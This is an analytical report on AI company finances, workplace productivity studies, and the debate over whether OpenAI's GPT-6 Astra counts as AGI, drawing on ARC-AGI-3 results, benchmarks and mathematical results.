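Anthropic's spending commitments are a better reason for doubt. The company has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). It can cover that part with the $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit it had at the end of September, according to Nolan. The other $825 billion or so is about 12 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of $68 billion a year, so paying for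 it will probably take a lot more growth or investors' money.

OpenAI is much further from a profit. It spent about $2.09 for each dollar of revenue, before counting share-based pay. That was an improvement on the second quarter, for which The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* put OpenAI's operating loss, including share-based pay, at $12.3 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion.

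Together the two companies earned revenue at a rate of about $108 billion a year, less than a fifth of Cahn's $600 billion. His figure covered the whole industry, but it was based on spending in 2024, and spending has grown a great deal since then. On this evidence, people will pay for AI companies' products, but the companies haven't yet earned back what they have spent.

These accounts are a poor guide to how capable the models are. OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models have similar abilities, but the companies' adjusted margins differ by 124 percentage points. An AI company's losses also reflect both sales of today's model and the cost of developing the next one. The research firm Sacra calculates that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure, but that spending covers more than answering customers' requests, so the ratio doesn't show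 how profitable each answer is.

### The companies that buy it

The most famous evidence that buyers got nothing for their money is *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from MIT's Project NANDA. *The GenAI Divide* is based on a review of more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviews with people from 52 organisations, and a survey of 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, all done between January and June 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the researchers found that 95% of organisations saw no effect on profit and loss from their official AI projects, despite total investment of $30 billion to $40 billion. The figure "spooked" the stock market (Kahn, 2025, *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*), and many technology companies' shares fell sharply.

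The 95% figure concerns custom AI tools that a company builds or buys for a particular task. The worst of its several problems is that it counts companies that never tried such a tool as failures. Wiblin, who made a widely shared critique for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that only about 20% of the companies had run a pilot. Of every 100 companies, then, about 20 tried a custom tool and five succeeded, which is a success rate of about 25% among those that tried.

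The report also set a high bar for success. In the definition that Marketing AI Institute quotes, a tool had to get beyond the pilot stage and show a measurable return six months later. 80,000 Hours adds that the effect on productivity or profit had to be "marked and sustained", and that the report defined neither word. Large companies can take six months to approve a minor purchase, and Penn (2025) notes in *Why 95% of People Calling the MIT AI Study a Failure* that Challapally and colleagues themselves warned that this period might be too short for complex systems.

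The Wharton professor Kevin Werbach found no explanation of how the researchers calculated the 95% figure, according to LeadDev's *If 95% of generative AI pilots fail, what's going wrong?* (2025). Wiblin also complains that the researchers were all developing or selling the kind of agent software they recommended as the solution.

Wiblin makes his own mistake, though, when he writes that over 90% of staff at the surveyed companies regularly used tools like ChatGPT for work. In Fortune's account, 90% is the share of companies where workers used personal chatbot accounts, often without permission. Only 40% of companies had official subscriptions. If unofficial use helped, the benefit would not have appeared in the results of official projects.

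The 95% figure is unsuitable as a failure rate. The 25% figure makes more sense but rests on very few successes, since 5% of 153 leaders is about eight people and 5% of 52 organisations is about three. The researchers' explanation for the failures is more useful than either percentage. According to another article in Fortune (2025), they blamed a "learning gap", meaning that the tools did not adapt to the way a company worked. This is probably the same weakness that gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing long-term memories.

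Buyers' later spending is better evidence about 2026. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, and Sacra reports that more than 11,900 customers each paid it at least $100,000 in the year to September. Those customers spent an average of about $2.2 million each and supplied 74% of its revenue. Companies don't usually increase their spending this fast on something they find useless, but they may in a boom, when managers fear falling behind. The spending is therefore more reliable evidence of what buyers expect than of what they have gained.

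Software companies have some direct measurements, with mixed results. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains. The company gains less than the individual developer does because colleagues have to check the extra code.

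### Programmers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. The 16 developers in the trial had worked on their own open-source projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

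Each developer listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used the equivalent of a coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI for that job. There were 246 jobs, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, along with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The effect of AI is the percentage change in average completion time:

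S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI disallowed) − 1

A negative number means that AI saved time. The regression behind the estimate also took account of how hard each job was.

| | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the work | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
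| Measured | +19% |

A job that would have taken two hours without AI took about two hours and 23 minutes with it. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The most useful finding is that the developers believed AI had made them faster. Surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them could contain the same error.

The slowdown is weaker evidence about how the models compare with people. The trial compared experts working alone with experts who had an AI assistant, and a skilled human assistant new to the project might have slowed them down too. These developers knew their code about as well as anyone could, which gave them the same advantage that insiders had over contractors in METR's experiment on its own code. Becker and colleagues also warned that the result might not hold for other kinds of work or later models.

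The earlier result soon stopped holding. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, including ten from the first trial. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced completion time by 18% for the returning developers (95% interval: 38% faster to 9% slower) and by 4% for the new ones (15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include zero, so neither estimate rules out no effect.

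METR thinks these estimates are probably too low, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running couldn't easily say how long a task had taken.

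METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that newer models speed developers up, though METR can't say by how much. Developers' reluctance to work without AI is weak evidence for this, since those in the first trial liked AI while it was slowing them down.

The gains may be much larger inside the AI companies. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates from this that if each line of code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents must have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Kwa's assumption about the code is a big one, because AI tends to write longer code than people need, which is why Becker and colleagues did not count lines.

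### Scientists and everyone else

Scientists report that AI saves them a lot of time. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain and found that nearly half used AI every day. The average saving was just under seven hours a week, and most of that time went back into research. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) reports that the average covers only scientists who reported a net saving, so the figure for all scientists must be lower. The respondents came from online panels, which may attract frequent users of AI, and many of the researchers who ran the survey work for Google, which sells AI.

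Among scientists who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output, Codreanu told Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. About 44% of the scientists said the main obstacle in their research had moved to a later stage, such as running experiments or collecting data, and 41% had a bigger backlog of untested hypotheses. If AI made half of a scientist's job instantaneous and left the other half unchanged, the scientist could at most double their output. A biologist who gets ten times as many ideas but has the same laboratory may gain even less.

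Most workers save little or no time with AI. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 20,275 American workers in the summer of 2026. Of these workers, 55% used AI for work less than once a month. A third used it at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week. The 9% who saved at least eight hours a week accounted for more than half of the total hours saved.

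The time savings varied greatly by industry. Three-quarters of workers in information and technology said AI saved them at least an hour a week, compared with 26% in health care and social assistance and 20% in hospitality and other services. Employers in all these industries could buy much the same models, so much of the difference comes from how far each workplace has adopted AI and from the jobs themselves, many of which involve feeding, lifting or caring for people. Among AI users, 83% of those whose employers had given them formal training saved at least an hour a week, compared with 67% of the rest, although employers may offer training where AI is already most useful.

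### Output per hour across the economy

Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is ordinary growth, at the low end of the range for the past two years. For comparison, Codreanu and colleagues cite growth of roughly 2% a year in output per person over the last 150 years.

Economists have disagreed about how much of such growth is due to AI. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu predicted that AI would raise American productivity by about 0.5% in total over the following decade. Early in 2025, using workers' reports of time saved, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming estimated that generative AI might already have raised it by 1.1%.

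A similar calculation with the 2026 survey gives a higher figure. If 9% of workers save at least eight hours a week, and another 24% save at least one, the average across all workers is at least

0.09 × 8 + 0.24 × 1 = 0.96 hours a week

The reported time savings equal 2.4% of a 40-hour week. Spread over the nearly four years since ChatGPT came out, they would add about 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which ordinary variation in the statistics could easily hide. The calculation assumes that people report their savings accurately and use the time to produce something. METR's first trial gives good reason to doubt the first assumption, and workers who finish early may go home instead of doing more work.

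So the national figures are compatible with a modest benefit from AI or with none. At least up to September 2026, they rule out the kind of surge that Todd expects from a system able to do almost everything people do. They show little about the models released since then.

### Do poor returns mean weak AI?

A capable AI system can earn its maker very little, although Mukobi listed poor returns as a sign that AI didn't quite work yet. Suppose an AI does a job worth $100 to a customer and costs $20 to run. A company with no rivals could charge nearly $100 and keep almost $80. If a rival offers an equally good model, the price might fall to $21 and the profit to $1, even though the AI does the job as well as before. The customer then gets nearly all the benefit. This kind of price competition has begun. Nolan reports that price reductions and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue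 between the second and third quarters, and Dina mentions "aggressive price cuts" at OpenAI.

Customers may also take years to benefit. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners rearranged the machines, which took decades. An office that uses AI to draft contracts in minutes but still waits two weeks for a manager's approval will not finish many more contracts.

High returns don't prove general ability either. The software that chooses which ads to show people has earned Google and Meta enormous sums, but it can't write a letter.

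A good reply to all this is that people would pay for the work if it were good enough. When the best agent of 2025 attempted 240 freelance projects, clients would have accepted only six of the results. Reorganisation and price competition don't explain that, because the clients wanted the work and had already bought it from freelancers. The cost of reorganising a firm around AI can itself be a sign that the AI lacks an ability human workers have. A company doesn't redesign its procedures for each new employee, because the employee learns them by watching and asking. If an AI could do the same, firms could put it straight to work. *Four Phases of AGI* similarly describes human-level systems as easy to fit into the existing workforce, and gives the hypothetical example of a corporation that doubles its effective workforce in weeks.

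This reply is strongest where buyers have tried the AI and can say what was wrong with it, as with the freelance projects or the tools that failed to adapt. It is much weaker for totals such as company profits or national productivity, which also depend on laws, prices, habits and the 55% of workers who don't regularly use AI. Where the reply does hold, it is mostly evidence that particular abilities are missing, above all learning on the job. A system without that ability could be worth little to an employer and still outperform most people on most other tasks, so it isn't necessarily below human level on average.

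### OpenAI's test

Current systems almost certainly don't meet OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Developers still review AI's code and scientists still check its answers, so much of the work isn't highly autonomous. The requirement to outperform humans at most work is even harder to meet, because OpenAI's wording doesn't exclude physical work, and chatbots can't cook, clean or nurse. Even if the definition covered only work done at a computer, current systems would probably fall short, because the average worker still does nearly all of their own job, judging by the survey of American workers.

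That survey measures how much people use AI, but the definition concerns what AI can do, so the survey alone can't show whether current AI meets it. Perhaps AI could already do far more office work than employers have given it. But if it could outperform people at most of that work, unsupervised and more cheaply, some companies would probably have replaced most of their office staff with it by now and undercut their rivals.

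Failing OpenAI's test doesn't make a system below-human, however, because every human would fail it too. The definition compares one kind of system with the specialists in each occupation, and a system could fall well short of those specialists and still be better than the average person at most paid work.

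## GPT-6 Astra and the claim that AGI has arrived

OpenAI almost certainly hasn't built AGI as its own charter defines it. But on 3 September 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing on the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Academics had said similar things about earlier models, but Astra, unlike those models, had learned unfamiliar games more efficiently than the typical human player on a test designed to show what people could do and AI couldn't.

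### What Brockman and Huang said

Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to judge for themselves, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Asked whether Astra could mark AGI's arrival, he said, "I think it might be about this model." Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports that Brockman had once expected AGI to come in one big moment and now thought it had come in pieces. He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold".

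"AGI has arrived," Jensen Huang posted on X on 6 September, adding that another 400,000 of Nvidia's processors were on their way. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia sold the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra, and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Huang had already announced AGI's arrival once that year, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to TechSpot (2026), so by his own account AGI arrived before OpenAI released Astra. Semafor reported that spring that the physicist who invented the term also thought AGI had arrived.

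The AGI Society, a researchers' organisation that Goertzel has chaired, found no definition, test or threshold in either man's statement. Without one, nobody can say which tasks Astra would have to fail for the claim to be false.

A few months earlier, Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI had achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes this long-standing term in the two companies' agreement. A 2023 version reportedly defined AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. From October 2025, a panel of independent experts had to verify any declaration of AGI.

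Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement in April 2026. Microsoft now has a licence until 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies. Siegler reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Brockman described AGI at the launch as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and no longer a contractual trigger. He could therefore announce an AGI era without affecting payments between the companies or having to convince a panel.

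### Games without instructions

The best evidence for the claim is Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, the successor to Chollet's visual puzzles. The ARC Prize foundation, which runs the tests, launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation counts a system as AGI if it can learn anything a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games that the player has never seen. Nobody explains the rules or says what counts as winning. The player has to experiment to learn how the game responds, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The games require only basic knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as that the world contains separate objects.

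ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. Every game had players who solved it. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. The baseline leaves out anyone who gave up, so it is probably somewhat better than a typical person would manage.

A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with that baseline. A model that finishes a level by trying every possible move earns little credit. Hard levels also count for more than introductory ones. A score of 1% therefore doesn't mean that a model failed 99% of the levels.

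In March every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder. Chollet said at the time that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and in September, less than six months after the March results, Astra scored either 63% or almost 100%, depending on the harness.

### One model, two scores

ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same simple interface. The model can carry forward notes that it chooses to write, but the harness discards the rest of its reasoning after each action. The second harness uses features of OpenAI's own system. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long. ARC Prize ran Astra in both, at six settings for how much the model reasons:

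| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, harness that keeps reasoning | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
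| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The harness made much more difference to Astra's score than the reasoning setting. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness, 34 points above its best result in the standard one. The second harness was also cheaper at every setting, presumably because Astra didn't have to keep working out the same things.

Earlier models had also scored higher with better harnesses. In July OpenAI reported that two settings had tripled its scores on the test. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Nvidia built a harness in which Claude Opus 5 cleared every level, though it had scored only 30.2% on the official test. So in July, earlier models already had some of the ability that seemed to arrive with Astra.

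On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%, which is a very large improvement in two months. Many reports compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, but Astra got that score on a different harness.

The standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, and ARC Prize gave that reason for using it when OpenAI complained in July, according to The Decoder. The second harness is fairer for comparing a model with people. The human players could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and most would have done much worse if someone had wiped their memory after every move and left them only their notes. ARC Prize partly disagrees because it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, but a person who needs their memory to do a job is still able to do it.

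Brockman made a similar argument in the Stratechery interview. His interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that never stops learning. Brockman replied that it was a detail whether a system stored memories in its weights or wrote them on a scratchpad, as long as it could learn and adapt. He was surprised by how well the scratchpad had worked. His view fits ARC-AGI-3, where a record of earlier reasoning was enough. It fits the shop in San Francisco less well, where the AI manager wrote down a rule about lateness and then didn't look at it for months.

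### Fewer moves than the median player

In the harness that keeps its reasoning, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The leading models tended to be about as efficient as people once they had figured out how a game worked. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected models to need far more exploration than people even on games they could solve.

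Astra kept track of the games in its own shorthand, which looked a little like algebra. One note recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, the direction the player was facing and that the player was carrying nothing. Other notes listed, in order, the changes Astra planned to make to parts of a mechanism.

ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. In a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program for finding its way, then one for combat, one for predicting where the patrols would go, and one for checking those predictions against what happened. The human players had no such tools, so these results are better evidence of what Astra can do with a computer than of how it compares with people.

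People were much cheaper, though. ARC Prize paid its players $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. They attempted about nine games each, which comes to $12.78 per attempt before bonuses. Astra's best run cost $18,817, enough to pay for about 1,470 human attempts at that rate. ARC Prize adds that the energy a brain uses in a session would cost less than a cent as electricity, but this comparison isn't useful to an employer, who has to pay for the person's time.

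### Why ARC Prize doesn't call it AGI

ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Mike Knoop, one of its founders, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it had warned that a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system was AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, none of which is true of running a café.

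ARC Prize has now replaced or outgrown its test three times, so it is reasonable to suspect it of moving the goalposts. But the foundation gave its warning before any model did well. Its reason is also good, since people who are good at small logical games are not always good at running things.

The result removes one argument for calling current systems below-human. Chollet had criticized LLMs for having skill without the ability to learn efficiently, but Astra learned these games from less experience than people needed. However, the result concerns only learning within a game. Training Astra took more than 100,000 processors and far more text than anyone could read, so the model is efficient only if its training is excluded.

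Other companies caught up within ten weeks. These are some of the scores in ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't specify the harness:

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 17 November | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 10 November | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 9 November | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 28 September | 83.9% | 72.44% |
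| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 21 September | 61.4% | 10.05% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 17 October | 78.1% | 5.81% |

If Astra's score made it AGI, at least three companies had AGI by mid-November. The lower rows show that some good models still lack this ability. DeepSeek's model solved more than three-quarters of the static puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 but did very badly when it had to explore.

ARC Prize also runs a competition with $2 million in prizes and separate tracks for ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI-3 and research papers, with results scheduled for 4 December. The organisers want entrants to publish their methods, so the competition is a better guide to what outside researchers can achieve with open methods than to what the companies' best models can do.

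### Older tests and office work

The AGI Society compared Astra with a long list of tests that researchers had proposed, some of them long before LLMs. To pass Steve Wozniak's coffee test, a machine must walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee. To pass Goertzel's robot student test, a robot must enrol at a university and earn a degree the way human students do. To pass Nils Nilsson's employment test, machines must be able to do the jobs people get paid for.

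The comparison has large gaps. The society had only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace test, which checks whether a machine can create something its designers can't explain. It also listed benchmarks for robots and self-driving cars, although most definitions of AGI now leave out physical tasks. Astra may have abilities that haven't been tested, so the gaps are more a reason to doubt Brockman's confidence than to doubt Astra.

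For Nilsson's test, the closest evidence comes from Astra's scores on computer use and office work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* includes these results:

| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best Claude model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer, with partial credit) | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
| OpenAI's internal design tasks | 50.0% | 47.4% | 35.8% |
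| AutomationBench (professional work) | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |
| OpenAI's internal data-science tasks | 40.9% | 30.5% | 34.7% |

Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 75 for Sol. OpenAI also says Astra can design a circuit board in specialist software and draft a tax return from an employee's wage statement. Few people can do both, but a score of 41% on professional work suggests that an employer would still have to check much of its work.

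These figures can't show whether Astra is below human level, because OpenAI gives no human scores for comparison. An accountant might get 90% on AutomationBench and a randomly chosen adult 10%. ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, did have a human baseline, which proved attainable.

Independent results were less impressive than OpenAI's. The Next Web reports that the research firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its general index of intelligence, the same as Sol and five points below Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released two days before Astra. Astra improved on long pieces of office work but got worse on a set of tasks weighted by economic value. If Astra counts as AGI, then at least by this index there is as good a case that Fable 5.1 was AGI first.

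Some of OpenAI's published scores also changed after the launch. According to The Next Web, Forlini compared saved copies of the launch post and found five changed scores. Astra's score for making false statements, for example, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points from run to run. Changes of that size matter in competition between companies but hardly affect the argument about AGI.

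### The ten tasks

Marcus wanted to know whether Astra could do any of ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, chose for a bet at the end of 2024. Marcus and Brundage bet at odds of 10 to 1 on what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They agreed that a system which managed eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality. The right-hand column is a rough guess at who can do each task now:

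| Task | People who can do it |
|---|---|
| Watch a new film, follow its twists and summarise it without making anything up | Most adults |
| Read a new novel and answer questions about the characters and their motives | Most adults who read novels |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve its puzzles | Most people who play games |
| Write short, engaging biographies with no invented facts | Many educated adults |
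| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Lawyers |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Very few programmers |
| Turn any written mathematical proof into a form a computer can check | A few specialists |
| Write Pulitzer-standard books with little or no human help | Very few people |
| Write Oscar-standard screenplays with little or no human help | Very few people |
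| Make Nobel-standard scientific discoveries with little or no human help | Very few people |

It is hard to think of anyone who could do eight of these. A reader of the original post rightly objected that the books, screenplays and discoveries were closer to superintelligence than to AGI. A system could fail all three and still outperform nearly everyone. The tasks are a good test of whether one system can do the work of many different experts, which is also the standard in OpenAI's charter, but a poor test of whether it performs below the average person.

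On launch day, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. He thought Astra looked like a genuine advance and was delighted that it used symbols to model the games, since he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needed symbolic models of the world. He thought the key question was how robust this ability was, and he expected plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

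Since then, the evidence has become strong for two of the tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is close to the video game task, although its games are much simpler than commercial ones. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished *Pokémon FireRed* using only the picture on the screen. In early 2026, Todd could still say that models were worse than children at Pokémon. The best evidence for the mathematical proof task is that Astra put another model's proof about fluid flow into a form a computer could check. However, the task covers "any proof", which is a higher standard than a few famous ones.

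The case for Nobel-standard discoveries depends on whether mathematics counts and how much people helped. Biographies and legal briefs require a model that doesn't make things up, and Astra's hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' knowledge test was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor. A model that can look up its sources should do better, but the bet allows no invented cases. Even a generous judge in December 2026 would probably credit AI with fewer than the eight tasks it needs, with a year left in the bet.

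### Mathematics no person had managed

The strongest evidence of ability beyond any person's comes from mathematics. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. OpenAI also published two results about the gaps between prime numbers that Astra helped prove. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that limit to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186. The other result improved, for the first time in more than 80 years, part of an estimate of how large the gaps can get.

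Bigger results followed within weeks. Days after the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. In October it announced that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991 and concerns how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles two other central conjectures. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this claim about the distribution of prime numbers since 1859.

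Astra did not produce all of these results. The AGI Society notes that the Navier–Stokes proof came from a more capable internal OpenAI model, and that Astra only formalised and checked it afterwards. A result from an unreleased model is evidence of what AI can do, but it can't show that Astra, the model Brockman was describing, is AGI.

Together, though, the results show that the best AI can now do some mathematics that no human has been able to do. This fits Mukobi's description of moderately superhuman AGI, which does things that no known person could have done. In a September declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 25 Fields Medalists, including Terence Tao, accepted that AI could solve major problems. They complained that solving famous problems is only a stand-in for the real goal of understanding. Mathematicians also have to choose good questions and explain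 the answers, and a proof is poor evidence of either skill.

Astra is also far better than most people at computer security. OpenAI says that, without its usual safeguards, the model used previously unknown flaws to break into well-protected browsers. Axios reports that Astra is the first model to reach the "critical" level in OpenAI's rules on cybersecurity risk.

Success in these two fields doesn't make a system general. Deep Blue played chess better than any human but was not considered AGI. Unlike Deep Blue, the model that worked on prime numbers can also play unfamiliar games and fill in forms. But its strength in mathematics can offset weaknesses elsewhere only if scores are averaged in a way that allows this.

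### "Barely competent"

Several academics thought Brockman had gone much too far. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, quotes the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who said that ARC-AGI-3 measured "a very specific part of AGI" and that there would probably never be a single test for all of it. Rebecca Johnson objected to inferring an "AGI era" from particular tests.

Walsh is right that no single test can establish that a system is general, but by the same reasoning a single failure can't rule it out. Arguments on either side have to rest on a full profile of the system's abilities, which nobody had published for Astra.

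Marcus was harsher about Huang than about the model. He accused Huang of offering "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Forrester, a technology advisory firm, agreed that Huang's post sounded like marketing. But it also criticised Marcus for judging Astra by the ten tasks from his bet instead of by *A Definition of AGI*, which he had helped to write.

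Forrester had published its own definition in August 2025. It requires software that can pursue goals in different domains by learning new skills, working with people and machines, and building software tools. The firm expected AGI to arrive in stages, beginning with a "competent" stage at some point from 2026 to 2030. It judged that Astra had reached this stage:

| Criterion | Forrester's judgment of Astra |
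|---|---|
| Building tools | Met, because Astra wrote its own programs to solve the ARC games |
| Learning | Barely met, because what Astra learns is lost when the session ends |
| Collaboration | Weak, because models can clarify a goal but don't adapt to a colleague over months |

This means nearly the same as Mukobi's label. Forrester accepts that the system is general enough to be AGI but says it isn't very good yet. The word "competent" is misleading, because Forrester's first stage requires only that a system work within a specific domain under close supervision. A system could easily meet that standard and still be only Emerging on Google DeepMind's scale, one level below Competent.

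The low bar is also the main weakness of Forrester's verdict. Software that is effective in one domain under close supervision is hard to tell from a good specialised tool, and the firm was assessing its own forecast. Its criticisms of Astra are more persuasive than the label it chose. Almost any employee can remember last month's lessons and get used to a colleague's habits, so these are weaknesses compared with ordinary people, not only experts. But Forrester didn't compare Astra with people on anything else, so its verdict can't show that Astra is below human level on average.
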